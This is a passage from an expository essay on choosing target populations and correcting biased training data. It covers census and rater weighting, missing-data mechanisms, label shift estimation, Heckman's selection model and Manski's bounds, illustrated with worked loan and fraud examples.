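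Those higher shares don't match any real population of captions. They don't match the world either, because a photograph of a dog leaves out countless things, such as parrots and pianos, and there is no correct number of them for a caption to mention. Similarly, the rate at which motorcycles crash doesn't determine how many sentences should be about crashes. A developer who wants the model to learn about the world therefore still has to decide what the model should be able to do, and then test which captions teach it to do that.

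Matching the text that exists is the right aim for some purposes. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the example of a coin that favours heads. A model that continues a story should say "heads" as often as writers do. A model that has to guess the next toss should always say "heads", because that gives it the best chance of being right. Someone who wants to know the coin's bias needs the actual probability of heads. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability in its answer, though they concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated.

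### What "representative" can mean

Developers sometimes avoid naming a population by calling their data "representative". The statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller surveyed uses of this term in 1979 and found six meanings, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) list in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*:

- praise for the data, without any argument
- the absence of selective forces, so that nothing favoured some cases over others
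- a miniature, with every group in its true proportion
- a typical or ideal case
- coverage, with every relevant group present in some number
- a sampling method that the writer goes on to describe.

Weighting to the 80/20 split makes the lender's data a miniature of its applicants, at least in the proportions of the two groups. Coverage requires only that both groups appear, so the unweighted data already has it in the weakest sense. A lender that collected 500 people from each group would have better coverage, though its data would be a less accurate miniature. Reweighting is a poor substitute for collecting more people, since a weight of 25 makes 20 people count as 500 without adding anyone new. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard still found recent machine-learning work that called data representative without support. One example is a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, which its creators declared representative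 of all possible time-sensitive information. Compilers of text collections disagree even more about what "representative" means, and Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) list ten meanings.

Chasalow and Levy add the political senses of "representative". A political representative stands for other people and, according to some theories, should resemble them. These senses give the word an appeal that a purely statistical term would lack. George Gallup, who promoted opinion polls in the 1930s and 1940s, presented them as a way to restore the voice of the common man. Yet according to the historian Igo, whom Chasalow and Levy cite, his early polls included too few black people, immigrants, women and poor people, partly because these groups didn't fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter. This was a factual error if the pollsters meant to match the actual electorate, and the polls' failure in the 1948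 election exposed it. But an election result couldn't have proved the pollsters wrong if they meant to match the electorate they thought proper.

Political representation also raises the question of whether, and how closely, representatives should resemble the people they represent. A committee that oversees an AI system might include members of each affected group in proportion to their numbers, or give extra seats to groups that have long been ignored. Chasalow and Levy point out that people call both kinds of committee "representative", and that experts who resemble nobody in the affected groups may sometimes protect those groups' rights better.

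### Two disputes about the US census

The US Constitution requires a census every ten years to divide the seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Two disputes about the census are easy to confuse because both concern whether the total is right.

One question is how many people the census misses. After the 2020 census, the Census Bureau ran a separate survey and compared the people it found with the census records. It estimated a net undercount of 3.3% for black residents and 5.0% for Hispanic residents, and an overcount of 1.6% for non-Hispanic white residents. Critics can question these estimates, since people who avoid a census may also avoid the follow-up survey, but that disagreement is about how many residents there are. If the estimates are right, each black resident in the records should get a weight of 1/(1 − 0.033), or about 1.034.

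The other dispute is about who ought to be counted. The Fourteenth Amendment bases the division of seats on "the whole number of persons in each State", which includes children and other people who can't vote. In a July 2020 memorandum, President Trump called for excluding immigrants without legal status from the figures used to divide the seats. President Biden revoked the memorandum the following January. A complete list of residents and their legal status would show how many people the policy affected, but whether their weight should be 0 or 1 depends on what the law requires and on whom a legislature should represent.

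In 1999, the Supreme Court ruled that federal law prohibits using sampling to adjust the population counts that determine each state's number of House seats. The Court based its ruling on the wording of the Census Act, which permits sampling for other purposes, not on a finding that adjusted counts would be less accurate. A country can therefore have good reason to think weights would improve a count and still decide not to use them.

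### Whose ratings and opinions?

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. Raters compare or score answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answers they preferred. Raters are a sample too, and developers can weight them like survey respondents.

Suppose that half of a chatbot's users are under 40, but 80% of its raters are. Among the raters, 70% of those under 40 prefer short answers, compared with 30% of those who are older. Estimating from the raw ratings, 62% of users prefer short answers (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If each older rater counts four times as much as a younger one, the estimate falls to 50%. This is more accurate if the raters in each age group are like the users in it. But the developer still has to decide whether to give everyone medium-length answers, adapt to each user or ignore preferences about length.

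For factual questions, users' opinions are often the wrong target, however well a survey measures them. Wagner and Abend use figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults, in which about 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% weren't sure. A model that gave these answers in the same proportions would match public opinion and tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat. They add that even where every opinion is legitimate, a user who gets one picked at random can't see from the answer that people disagree. They prefer a single answer that describes the range of opinion.

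They make the same complaint about labels. If seven of ten annotators call a sentence sarcastic, some researchers wrongly treat 0.7 as the probability that the sentence is sarcastic, when it is the share of annotators who think so. The complaint is convincing when the writer's intention determines the correct label. It is less convincing for a label such as "offensive to most readers", which describes readers' reactions. For that kind of label, the developer needs annotators who resemble the readers, or weights that make up for the difference.

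Chasalow and Levy's history of crop statistics suggests a way to tell when raters should resemble a wider population. In 1862, a farming magazine asked readers in every town to choose someone of good judgement to estimate the local harvest, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were useful because they knew more than their neighbours. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, farmers began to report only on their own farms, and it then mattered whether those farms were typical. A company that hires doctors to check medical answers wants their knowledge, as the Department did with its early reporters, so it has no reason to weight them to resemble the public. If the company asks people which tone they like, it does matter whether those people are typical.

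The population is harder to choose for moral and political questions, because it isn't clear who the experts are, or whether a chatbot should defer to its users, to the citizens of the country where it operates or to everyone its answers affect. A survey can establish what each group thinks, and weights can correct for people who didn't respond, but neither can show which group's opinions should guide the model.

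### Does choosing a population impose values?

Since someone has to choose a population in all these cases, one might conclude that no correction is free of values:

1. Every correction needs a target population.
2. Choosing a target population is a value judgement.
3. Therefore every correction imposes values.

The first premise is true of accuracy corrections by definition. But a developer who leaves the data alone is also, in effect, choosing the distribution that the collection process happened to produce. If the argument is sound, it also counts against unweighted training, so it gives no reason to prefer raw data.

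Whether the second premise holds depends on what counts as a value judgement. In a weak sense, every choice of what to investigate is one, even the choice to measure a mountain, because people investigate what they care about. In a stronger sense, a value judgement takes a position on whose interests matter or what would be fair. Excluding immigrants from the figures used to divide House seats is a value judgement in this sense. Weighting loan records to match the people who applied need not be, since the lender may only want to know how many of them would repay. Even then, choosing this population may mean accepting an injustice that affected who applied, as the case of the discouraged applicants shows.

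The conclusion follows only if using a value judgement to choose the target makes the resulting weights a matter of values too, which is doubtful. Once the lender has chosen its 1,000 applicants, it can't also choose how many of them are in group B. If there are 300, the weight of 10 is wrong even for someone who thinks the lender should have studied a different population. Rudner's argument is a reason to be open about the uncertainty in a count, but it doesn't make every count equally good.

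Weights can be right or wrong for any target. Once the lender has decided on a 50/50 split, for example, the weights must be in the ratio of 1.25 to 25. But the lender can get that ratio wrong only by miscounting the training examples or making an arithmetic mistake. To match the applicants, the lender also has to find out something about people outside its training data, and it can be mistaken about them.

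The argument is stronger against claims that a correction is neutral. Developers can't match a population on every characteristic at once, so they have to choose which ones to use. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite ImageNet, whose creators tried to balance the people shown in it but could balance only one attribute at a time, because combining attributes such as race and gender left too few pictures. Whether matching on an attribute makes predictions more accurate is a factual question, but deciding which predictions most need to be accurate often involves a value judgment.

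General-purpose models leave the most room for choice, because no single task determines their population. A developer could see which weights each population produces, pick the population they prefer, and describe the reweighting as a correction. One way to check for this is to compare the populations chosen for different attributes in the same model. A developer who weights languages by number of first-language speakers but leaves occupations as they appear in web pictures is matching people in one case and existing images in the other. There might be a good reason for the difference, such as a lack of reliable labour statistics for most of the countries involved. If there isn't, the developer may have chosen which population to call the true one based on the result they wanted.

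## When weighting recovers the population

The lender has chosen its 1,000 applicants as the target population, but it has repayment records for only 420 of them. Whether weighting can make those 420 represent all 1,000 depends on why the other 580 records are missing.

### Three kinds of missing data

Let x stand for everything the lender recorded about all its applicants, such as group and income. Let y stand for whether an applicant would repay, which the lender learns only about people who get a loan. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

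- Data is **missing completely at random** if the selection probability depends on neither x nor y. The lender might have drawn 420 names from a hat. It would then expect about 336 borrowers from group A and 84 from group B, and would need no weights.
- Data is **missing at random** if the selection probability may depend on x but, among applicants with the same x, doesn't depend on y. The lender might have lent to half of group A and a tenth of group B, choosing by lot within each group.
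- Data is **missing not at random** if the selection probability depends on y even among applicants with the same x. Loan officers might have interviewed everyone and turned down people who seemed unreliable, without writing down their impressions. If those impressions were any good, the rejected applicants would have repaid less often than borrowers with identical files.

This classification grew out of a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. According to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013), that paper didn't mention data missing completely at random, and later authors changed the meaning of "missing at random". Rubin's condition concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, once disagreed in print about a dataset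 with no gaps. Heitjan said it was missing at random, since nothing was missing, but Diggle said it wasn't, because the chance of recording a value had depended on that value. Weighting needs the later, stronger condition because its guarantee is about the average over all the samples the lender could have ended up with.

### Why weighting works

Let N be the size of the target population, p(z) the share of it that consists of cases of kind z, and s(z) their selection probability. A kind of case is a combination of x and y, such as "group B, would repay". On average, the data contains N × p(z) × s(z) cases of kind z. If each has a weight of 1/s(z), their weighted losses add up to

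N × p(z) × s(z) × [1/s(z)] × loss(z) = N × p(z) × loss(z)

The selection probability cancels. Summing over all kinds of case and dividing by N gives

sum over all z of p(z) × loss(z)

which is the average loss in the population. The same argument works for the repayment rate if loss(z) is replaced by 1 for people who repay and 0 for people who don't.

One of the proof's three conditions is that the lender can work out s(z), which it needs to set the weight. If selection depends only on x, counting borrowers and applicants is enough. If selection also depends on y, the lender would have to know how many applicants would have defaulted, which is what it is trying to find out. The standard method therefore requires data that is missing at random.

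The cancellation also fails if s(z) is zero, so every kind of case in the population must have some chance of inclusion. It is exact only if the weight uses the true s(z). If a lender estimates a selection probability at half its true value, the cases with that probability count twice as much as they should.

The proof concerns the training objective, and the weights barely change how some neural networks turn out. But it guarantees that weighted averages match the population's. Suppose that 90% of group A and 70% of group B would repay, and that the borrowers in each group are typical of that group.

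| | Group A | Group B | Both groups | Repayment rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants who would repay | 720 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 860 of 1,000 | 86.0% |
| Borrowers who repaid, no weights | 360 of 400 | 14 of 20 | 374 of 420 | 89.0% |
| Borrowers who repaid, weights 2 and 10 | 720 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 860 of 1,000 | 86.0% |

Recording a variable isn't enough if the weights don't account for it. Suppose 120 people in group B have steady jobs, of whom 100 would repay, and 80 don't, of whom 40 would repay. The lender prefers steady jobs, so its 20 borrowers from group B include 18 people with one (15 repay) and only 2 without (1 repays). Giving all 20 a weight of 10 now produces an overall estimate of 88%, which is too high. The data is still missing at random, because the application form records employment. Weights of 120/18 (about 6.7) for people with steady jobs and 80/2 (40)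 for those without bring the overall estimate back to 86%.

### A group with no examples

Suppose the lender made no loans to the 80 people in group B without steady jobs. Their weight would be 80/0, which is undefined. Raising the weights of the other borrowers in group B wouldn't help, since they all have steady jobs. The repayment rate among all applicants would be 82% if none of the 80 would repay and 90% if all of them would, and the lender's records would be the same in both cases.

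A model trained on these records can still output a prediction for someone without a steady job. But that prediction relies on the assumption that patterns among other borrowers also hold for people without steady jobs. The lender could test this assumption by lending to some of them, but no choice of weights can test it.

### What weighting costs

Even correct weights make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can move it a long way. The usual measure of this comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, whose work on it *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) traces to 1965. In the form given by *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for survey weighting, it amounts to

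effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the lender's weights of 2 and 10, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (400 × 4 + 20 × 100), or about 278. The weighted average of 420 borrowers is about as precise as a plain average of 278 people drawn at random from the applicants. The weights that account for employment reduce the effective sample size to 179, and those that make the two groups count equally reduce it to 76.

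Kish's formula uses only the weights, and *balance* (2023), which describes another weighting package, notes that it assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. For the lender they are related. Repayment is less predictable in group B, where the weights are largest. If we treat the applicants as part of a much larger pool, the variance of the weighted estimate is

0.8² × (0.9 × 0.1)/400 + 0.2² × (0.7 × 0.3)/20 = 0.00056

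A random sample of about 213 people would have the same variance, so Kish's 278 is somewhat optimistic here.

Whether weighting is worth the added random error depends on how far off the unweighted rate is on average. Chance typically moves the unweighted rate by about 1.5 percentage points and the weighted one by 2.4, but the unweighted rate is also 3 points too high on average. The total error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is 3.4 points without weights and 2.4 with them. If 80% of group B would repay instead of 70%, the lender would gain nothing from weighting, because both estimates would have an error of about 2.1 points.

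### Errors in the weights

The lender can count its applicants, but most developers have to estimate selection probabilities. A small mistake matters most for people who were unlikely to be selected. If the lender had to estimate too and put group B's probability at 0.09 instead of 0.10, the weight would rise from 10 to 11.1. The same 0.01 mistake in group A would only raise the weight from 2 to 2.04.

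Cortes and colleagues proved a limit on how much such mistakes can harm a trained model. They considered a family of methods that includes support vector regression, and compared a model trained with perfect weights to one whose weights come from counting. With high probability, the gap between their errors in the true population is at most a constant times

B² × √(log m / n₀)

Here B is the largest weight, true or estimated, m is the number of distinct kinds of case in the training data, and n₀ is how often the rarest of them appears in the full, unlabelled sample. This simplified form omits a term for the confidence level. The constant is smaller for methods that restrict how closely the model fits its data. This is a worst-case limit, and actual damage may be much smaller. It can still help in deciding where to focus effort, because quadrupling the count of the rarest kind halves the limit,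 as does reducing the largest weight by about 30%.

They also tested estimated weights on nine datasets, drawing a biased training sample from each using known probabilities. One method used a decision tree to sort similar cases into clusters and counted how many from each cluster were in the sample. It beat unweighted training on all nine datasets. On BANK32NH, one of the nine, the error (relative to the variance of the outcome) was 0.903 without weights, 0.635 with the estimated weights and 0.610 with the true ones.

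Another method, kernel mean matching, picks weights that make the average features of the training data match those of the unlabelled sample. It did worse than no weights on four of the nine datasets. On California house prices, it raised the error from 0.395 to 0.595, even though the true weights would have lowered it to 0.360. The tests favoured weighting, because the researchers tried ten ways of biasing the sample for each dataset and kept the one where correct weights made the most difference. Weighting can therefore make a model worse even when the target population is clear and correct weights exist.

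### Covariate shift and label shift

Machine-learning researchers usually describe the problem as a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the population where the model will be used. Two special cases have standard names.

Under **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs x differs between the training data and the population, but the chance of each outcome given x is the same. The lender has this problem if it chose borrowers at random within each group. The weight for each kind of input is its share of the population divided by its share of the training data.

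Under **label shift**, the base rate differs between the training data and the population, but cases with the same outcome have the same mix of features in both. The bank that lost 98 of every 99 fraud files at random has this problem, because the surviving frauds resemble the lost ones. Each outcome's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the training data.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate the difference between covariate shift and label shift with pneumonia. During an epidemic, a patient with a cough becomes more likely to have the disease, but the disease still produces the same symptoms. A hospital that assumed covariate shift would treat the probability of pneumonia given a cough as unchanged, and so underestimate the risk. As a rough guide, covariate shift is plausible where the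 inputs cause the outcome, as income may affect repayment, and label shift is plausible where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Unlabelled data may not show which shift has occurred, because several assumptions can fit the same observations and call for different corrections, as Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*.

Label shift has a useful consequence, which is that a developer can estimate the true base rate without labelling any new cases. Suppose the bank's archive has a fraud rate of 1%, but the bank doesn't trust it. On labelled transactions that it kept out of training, its detector flags 80% of frauds and 5% of legitimate payments. The bank then runs the detector on a month of new payments and it flags 8% of them. If r is the real fraud rate,

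0.80 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r) = 0.08

so r = 0.03/0.75, or 4%. Matching the real population therefore requires a weight of about 4.1 on each fraud relative to a legitimate payment.

With more than two classes there is one equation for each, and the bank would solve them together. The numbers 80% and 5% then become a table called the confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each prediction for each true class. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true rates as the data grows if three things hold:

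- cases of each class look the same in both places
- every class that occurs in the population also occurs in the training data
- the confusion matrix is invertible, so that the equations have only one solution.

The detector doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. But if it flagged 10% of frauds and 5% of legitimate payments, the bank would divide by 0.05 instead of 0.75, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the share of flagged payments would shift the estimated fraud rate by 2 points. The first condition is the most likely to fail. If fraudsters have changed their methods and the detector now catches only half of frauds, the real fraud rate is 6.7%, but the equation with the old 80% still gives 4%.

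Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to epidemiology in the 1960s. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed an alternative that uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. It starts from the training base rate and repeats two steps until the numbers stop changing much. First, it adjusts every predicted probability to the current base rate, using the same odds rule as in the fraud example. Then it takes the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues tried it on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes.

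| True share of class 1 | Estimate from repeated adjustment | Estimate from confusion matrix | Accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy after repeated adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% |

Both estimates err towards the training rate of 50%. For the confusion matrix, one likely reason is that it was measured on the training data, where models make fewer mistakes than on new cases. A statistical test of whether the base rate had changed gave the right answer in all ten runs at each of the nine true shares tried, from 10% to 90%.

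Garg and colleagues showed that repeated adjustment approaches the true rates if the model is calibrated on the training distribution and its confusion matrix is invertible. Neural networks are often badly calibrated, so developers should usually recalibrate them first. After recalibration, repeated adjustment had an average squared error between a tenth and a half of the confusion-matrix method's, depending on the size of the shift. Garg and colleagues attribute the gain to information lost in the confusion matrix, which treats a payment with a 51% chance of fraud the same as one with a 99% chance. Researchers still build on the simpler confusion-matrix method. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) starts from the same system of equations.

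### Combining several biased samples

Developers often pool data from many sources, none of which covers the whole population. *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (Laforgue and Clémençon, 2019) shows when such sources can make up for each other's gaps.

Suppose the lender buys records from two other firms to learn about customers in the north, centre and south of a country. The first firm sampled the north and centre at the same rate, and has 300 northern and 100 central customers. The second sampled the centre and south at the same rate, and has 50 central and 100 southern customers. In the pooled records, the south looks like 18% of the population. But the north has three times as many customers as the centre in the first firm's data, and the south has twice as many as the centre in the second's. The true ratio of north to centre to south is therefore 3 to 1 to 2, which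 makes the south's share a third. A developer can weight the pooled records to match these proportions.

This works because both firms covered the centre. If the second firm had sampled only from the south, the data would not show how large the south is relative to the other regions. If neither firm had covered the south, there would be no southern cases to weight. *Fighting Selection Bias in Statistical Learning* (Clémençon, Laforgue and Vogel, 2022) states the general conditions that the sources must together cover the target population and overlap enough to link them all. The developer must also know how each source selected its cases, but need not know how large a part of the population it drew from.

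Laforgue and Clémençon proved that, under these conditions, the error shrinks with more data at the same rate as it would with an unbiased sample. The guarantee is much weaker when the overlap is small, which is a serious problem for images because two collections rarely contain nearly identical ones. Clémençon and colleagues address this by measuring overlap on a short numerical summary of each image, or on its label. They also showed that a good approximation of how each source selected its images is enough. But Laforgue and Clémençon write that without any knowledge of the selection process, no learning method can have statistical guarantees.

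### Recovering data that is missing not at random

Weighting is easiest when data is missing at random, but a correction is sometimes possible when it isn't. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, study this with missingness graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each incomplete variable has a companion variable that records whether its value is missing, and an arrow into the companion shows what causes the value to be missing.

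In one example, a school surveys its students' age, gender and obesity, but some students' obesity is unrecorded. The causal graph includes a variable for whether obesity was recorded. If students accidentally lost their questionnaires, no arrow points to that variable and the data is missing completely at random. If older teenagers refused to give their weight, the arrow comes from age, which the school knows for everyone, and the data is missing at random. If obese students were too embarrassed to answer, the arrow comes from obesity itself, and the data is missing not at random.

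A quantity is "recoverable" in their terms if some method would estimate it correctly given enough data, whatever the details of the distribution, as long as the graph is correct and every combination of values is sometimes fully recorded. This is close to what statisticians call **identified**, meaning that the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine a single value for the quantity.

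Some data that is missing not at random passes this test. Suppose that the lender's form asks about income and debts. People with large debts tend to leave the income box empty, and people with high incomes tend to leave the debts box empty. Each gap depends on a variable that is itself incomplete, so the data isn't missing at random. But if leaving one box empty doesn't affect the other, the chance that someone completes both is

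(chance of giving income, given debts) × (chance of giving debts, given income)

The lender can use the forms that state debts to estimate how often people with given debts state their income, and the forms that state income to estimate how often people with a given income state their debts. If people with large debts state their income half the time, and people with high incomes state their debts 40% of the time, a complete form showing large debts and a high income gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.4), or 5. This is inverse-probability weighting again, with selection probabilities that the lender estimates using incomplete forms.

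Mohan and Pearl also give a general rule for graphs in which one gap doesn't cause another. The full distribution is recoverable unless some variable is linked to its own companion, either directly or through a chain of variables that are each an effect of both their neighbours. Their example of a direct link is a survey in which the very rich and the very poor hide their incomes. With no other information, the true distribution could not be recovered even from infinitely many answers.

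Even then, a second variable can sometimes help. Suppose people's willingness to state their income depends only on whether it is high or low, and the survey records everyone's work experience. Among people who state a high income, 80% have long experience, compared with 30% of those who state a low one. Among all respondents, 45% have long experience. If h is the true share with high incomes, then 0.8 × h + 0.3 × (1 − h) = 0.45, so h is 30%. The bank used the same equation to find its fraud rate, with the detector's flags in place of experience.

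All these results depend on having the right graph. Xie, Xue and Wang (2026), in *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data*, note that when data is missing not at random, the observed data doesn't determine the full distribution without some assumption about why values are missing. They criticise methods that use neural networks to fill in missing values but overlook this problem, because several distributions can fit the observed data equally well and the method may settle on any of them. Their own method assumes that a variable's value doesn't affect whether that variable is missing, given the other variables and any hidden influences on what gets recorded. They think this is realistic for some medical tests. A doctor decides whether to do a lumbar puncture based on earlier examinations and the patient's wishes, and can't be influenced by a result that doesn't exist yet. If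 there is also some minimum chance that all the variables are recorded, the observed data determines the full distribution.

Two other recent papers address how much of the graph researchers need to know in advance. Ceriscioli, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data*, show that researchers can sometimes learn the causal relations between variables from the incomplete data. This requires that complete data would have been enough to learn them, that gaps don't cause one another, that no variable directly causes its own gaps, and that no hidden factor affects several variables. Scott, Valdano and Assaad (2026), in *Missing data and cluster graphs*, consider the case where researchers know only the relations between broad groups of variables, such as mental health, sexual behaviour and HIV status. They count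 a quantity as recoverable only if it is recoverable under every detailed graph that fits the rough one.

Neither Xie and colleagues' result nor Ceriscioli and colleagues' covers the loan officers who judged applicants by unrecorded impressions, because those impressions affected who got a loan and were also related to who would repay. The first result assumes that hidden influences on what gets recorded are unrelated to the data, and the second assumes that there are no hidden common causes. The lender could have avoided the problem by asking its officers to write their impressions down.

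## When the reason for missing examples is unknown

Most developers inherit their data and can't ask, for example, a loan officer why one applicant is in it and another isn't. They can still count the examples from each group and weight the groups to match their shares of the population, but this sometimes makes an estimate worse.

Suppose, as before, that 90% of group A and 70% of group B would repay, and that half of group A gets a loan, with those who would repay and those who would default equally likely to get one. In group B, only 5% of the people who would repay enter the data, compared with 20% of those who would default. This could happen if applicants with good prospects found cheaper loans elsewhere. The data then contains 7 people from group B who repaid and 12 who defaulted.

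| | Group A | Group B | Repayment rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants who would repay | 720 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 86.0% |
| Borrowers who repaid, no weights | 360 of 400 | 7 of 19 | 87.6% |
| Borrowers who repaid, weighted by group | 720 of 800 | 73.7 of 200 | 79.4% |

The weights (2 for group A and about 10.5 for group B) give the groups exactly the right shares, yet the error grows from 1.6 percentage points to 6.6. The raw data has two faults that nearly cancel out. It contains too few people from group B, which makes the repayment rate look too high, and too few repayers among them, which makes it look too low. Weighting by group removes the first fault but magnifies the second.

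### Why the records give no warning

The lender knows that of the 200 people in group B, 7 repaid, 12 defaulted and 181 have no recorded outcome. Because the total is fixed, these counts give only two independent numbers. A full account of what happened needs three: how many people would repay, the chance that a repayer enters the data and the chance that a defaulter does. Many combinations of these three numbers therefore fit the records perfectly.

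| People in group B who would repay | Repayer's chance of entering the data | Defaulter's chance | Expected records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 (the truth) | 5% | 20% | 7 repaid, 12 defaulted |
| 73.7 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 7 repaid, 12 defaulted |
| 188 | 3.7% | 100% | 7 repaid, 12 defaulted |
| 7 | 100% | 6.2% | 7 repaid, 12 defaulted |

Weighting by group assumes the second row is correct. A million more applicants wouldn't help the lender choose among the four rows, because they all predict the same proportions in the larger dataset. Checking that the weighted groups have the right sizes wouldn't help either, because they already do.

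A general version of this result comes from Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. Whenever a model with data missing not at random fits the observed data, some model with data missing at random fits it equally well. The lender can construct one in four steps:

1. Fit a model in which data is missing not at random, such as the first row of the table.
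2. Split its description of group B into people with and without recorded outcomes. Of the 19 with outcomes, 36.8% repaid. Of the 181 without, the model implies that 73.5% would repay.
3. Replace the 73.5% with 36.8%, so that people without recorded outcomes are like those with them.
4. Compare the fit of the two models. It is identical, because no record bears on the number that changed.

The two models differ only in what they imply about people whose outcomes nobody saw. Statisticians have tests for whether data is missing at random, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that these tests depend on the alternative model being right, which the observed data can't fully verify.

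The general recipe in the 2008 paper fills the gaps using the fitted model's figures for the whole population, which for group B means 70%. This always preserves the fit, but Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* that it produces data missing at random only under an extra condition. The lender's case doesn't meet that condition. If step 3 used 70%, about 134 people would repay, and they would still be less likely than defaulters to enter the data (5.2% against 18.1%). Using the rate among people with recorded outcomes avoids this problem. Morikawa and colleagues credit Robins and Gill with a 1997 proof that, for variables with finitely many values, a missing-at-random explanation exists for any distribution of observed data.

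Stronger assumptions about missing data can sometimes be tested. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives examples with two yes-or-no variables, either of which may be missing. The records then fall into nine categories, whose proportions give eight independent numbers. The models in these examples have only seven adjustable parameters, so some datasets will contradict them. A model that fits the data may still be wrong, since other models may fit too.

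### Heckman's selection model

Economists often respond by modelling how cases were selected. *Sample Bias As A Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977) treats selection bias as a mistake in specifying a regression, a formula that predicts an outcome from other variables. A regression on selected cases leaves out a variable it should include, and Heckman showed how to estimate that variable.

Suppose a lender wants to know how profitable loans to all its applicants would be, but sees profits only on loans that it approved. The model has two equations:

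profit = a + b × x + u

the lender approves the loan if c + d × x + e × z + v > 0

Here x is what the lender recorded about the applicant, and z is something that affects approval but not profit, such as how strict the loan officer is. The term u stands for everything unrecorded that affects profit, and v for everything unrecorded that affects approval. If officers' impressions help predict profit, applicants who make a good impression tend to have both a high v and a high u. Approved applicants then have a higher u on average than applicants as a whole, and an ordinary regression wrongly treats their profits as typical of all applicants with the same x.

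The standard version assumes that u and v together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with v scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Write t for c + d × x + e × z. The chance of approval is then Φ(t), the area under the bell curve to the left of t. Among approved applicants with this t, the average of u is

k × φ(t)/Φ(t)

where φ(t) is the height of the curve at t, and k measures how strongly the unrecorded influences on approval and profit go together. The ratio φ(t)/Φ(t) is the missing variable. It is large for applicants who had little chance of approval, because only an unusually good impression could have got them a loan. The method has four steps:

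1. Use all applicants, approved or not, to estimate how the chance of approval depends on x and z.
2. Calculate the ratio for each approved applicant.
3. Regress profit on x and the ratio among approved applicants. The ratio's coefficient is an estimate of k.
4. Predict profit for any applicant as a + b × x, without the ratio.

For a simple case without x, suppose the lender assigns applicants at random to two officers, who agree on which applicants look most promising but differ in strictness. One approves 20% and earns $380 per loan. The other approves 90% and earns $139. The ratios are 1.40 and 0.195, so a + 1.40k = 380 and a + 0.195k = 139. Solving these gives k = 200 and a = 100. Lending to everyone, which neither officer has done, would earn $100 per loan.

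The answer depends more on the bell curve assumption when even the more lenient officer rejects many applicants. Suppose that officer approves only 40% and earns $293 per loan. The bell curve still gives about $100 for lending to everyone. If v is instead spread evenly over a range, with average profit rising in a straight line as v rises, the answer is about $32. Both assumptions match both officers' profits exactly. With the officer who approves 90%, the two answers are close, at $100 and $105, because few applicants are left to guess about.

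The method also assumes that z has no direct effect on profit. If strict officers charge higher interest, the model will wrongly attribute part of the difference in profit to selection. Without any z, only the shape of the assumed curve separates the effect of selection from the effect of x. Stata, a widely used statistics program, has a *heckman* command that requires users to specify the selection equation, but no command can check these assumptions for them.

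### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski starts with what the data imply under almost no assumptions. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989), he showed that knowing the smallest and largest values an outcome can take is enough to put limits on its average.

Suppose a lender approves 60% of its applicants, and 90% of those repay. That makes 54% of all applicants who certainly repay. Nobody knows about the 40% whom it rejected. If none of them would have repaid, the rate for all applicants is 54%, and if all of them would have, it is 94%. In general,

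lower limit = share approved × repayment rate among the approved

upper limit = lower limit + share not approved

The gap between the limits equals the share of missing outcomes, so it stays at 40 points however many people apply. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, uses this kind of case to separate statistical uncertainty, which a larger sample reduces, from uncertainty that would remain even with an unlimited sample.

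Further assumptions can narrow the range. If rejected applicants would repay no more often than approved ones, the upper limit falls from 94% to 90%. This assumption is reasonable if loan officers choose better than chance, but it would be wrong for group B in the first example, where the missing people were more likely to repay than the borrowers. Without it, the limits for that lender's 1,000 applicants are 36.7% and 94.8%, a range that includes the true rate and both estimates.

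Even a wide range can settle a decision. If the repayment rate is somewhere between 54% and 94%, a lender that breaks even when half of borrowers repay can lend to everyone without losing money. A lender that needs 80% to repay can't tell from that range whether lending to everyone would lose money. Stronger assumptions could narrow the range, but Manski, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes a dilemma in which stronger assumptions give more powerful conclusions that people have less reason to believe.

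### Sensitivity analysis

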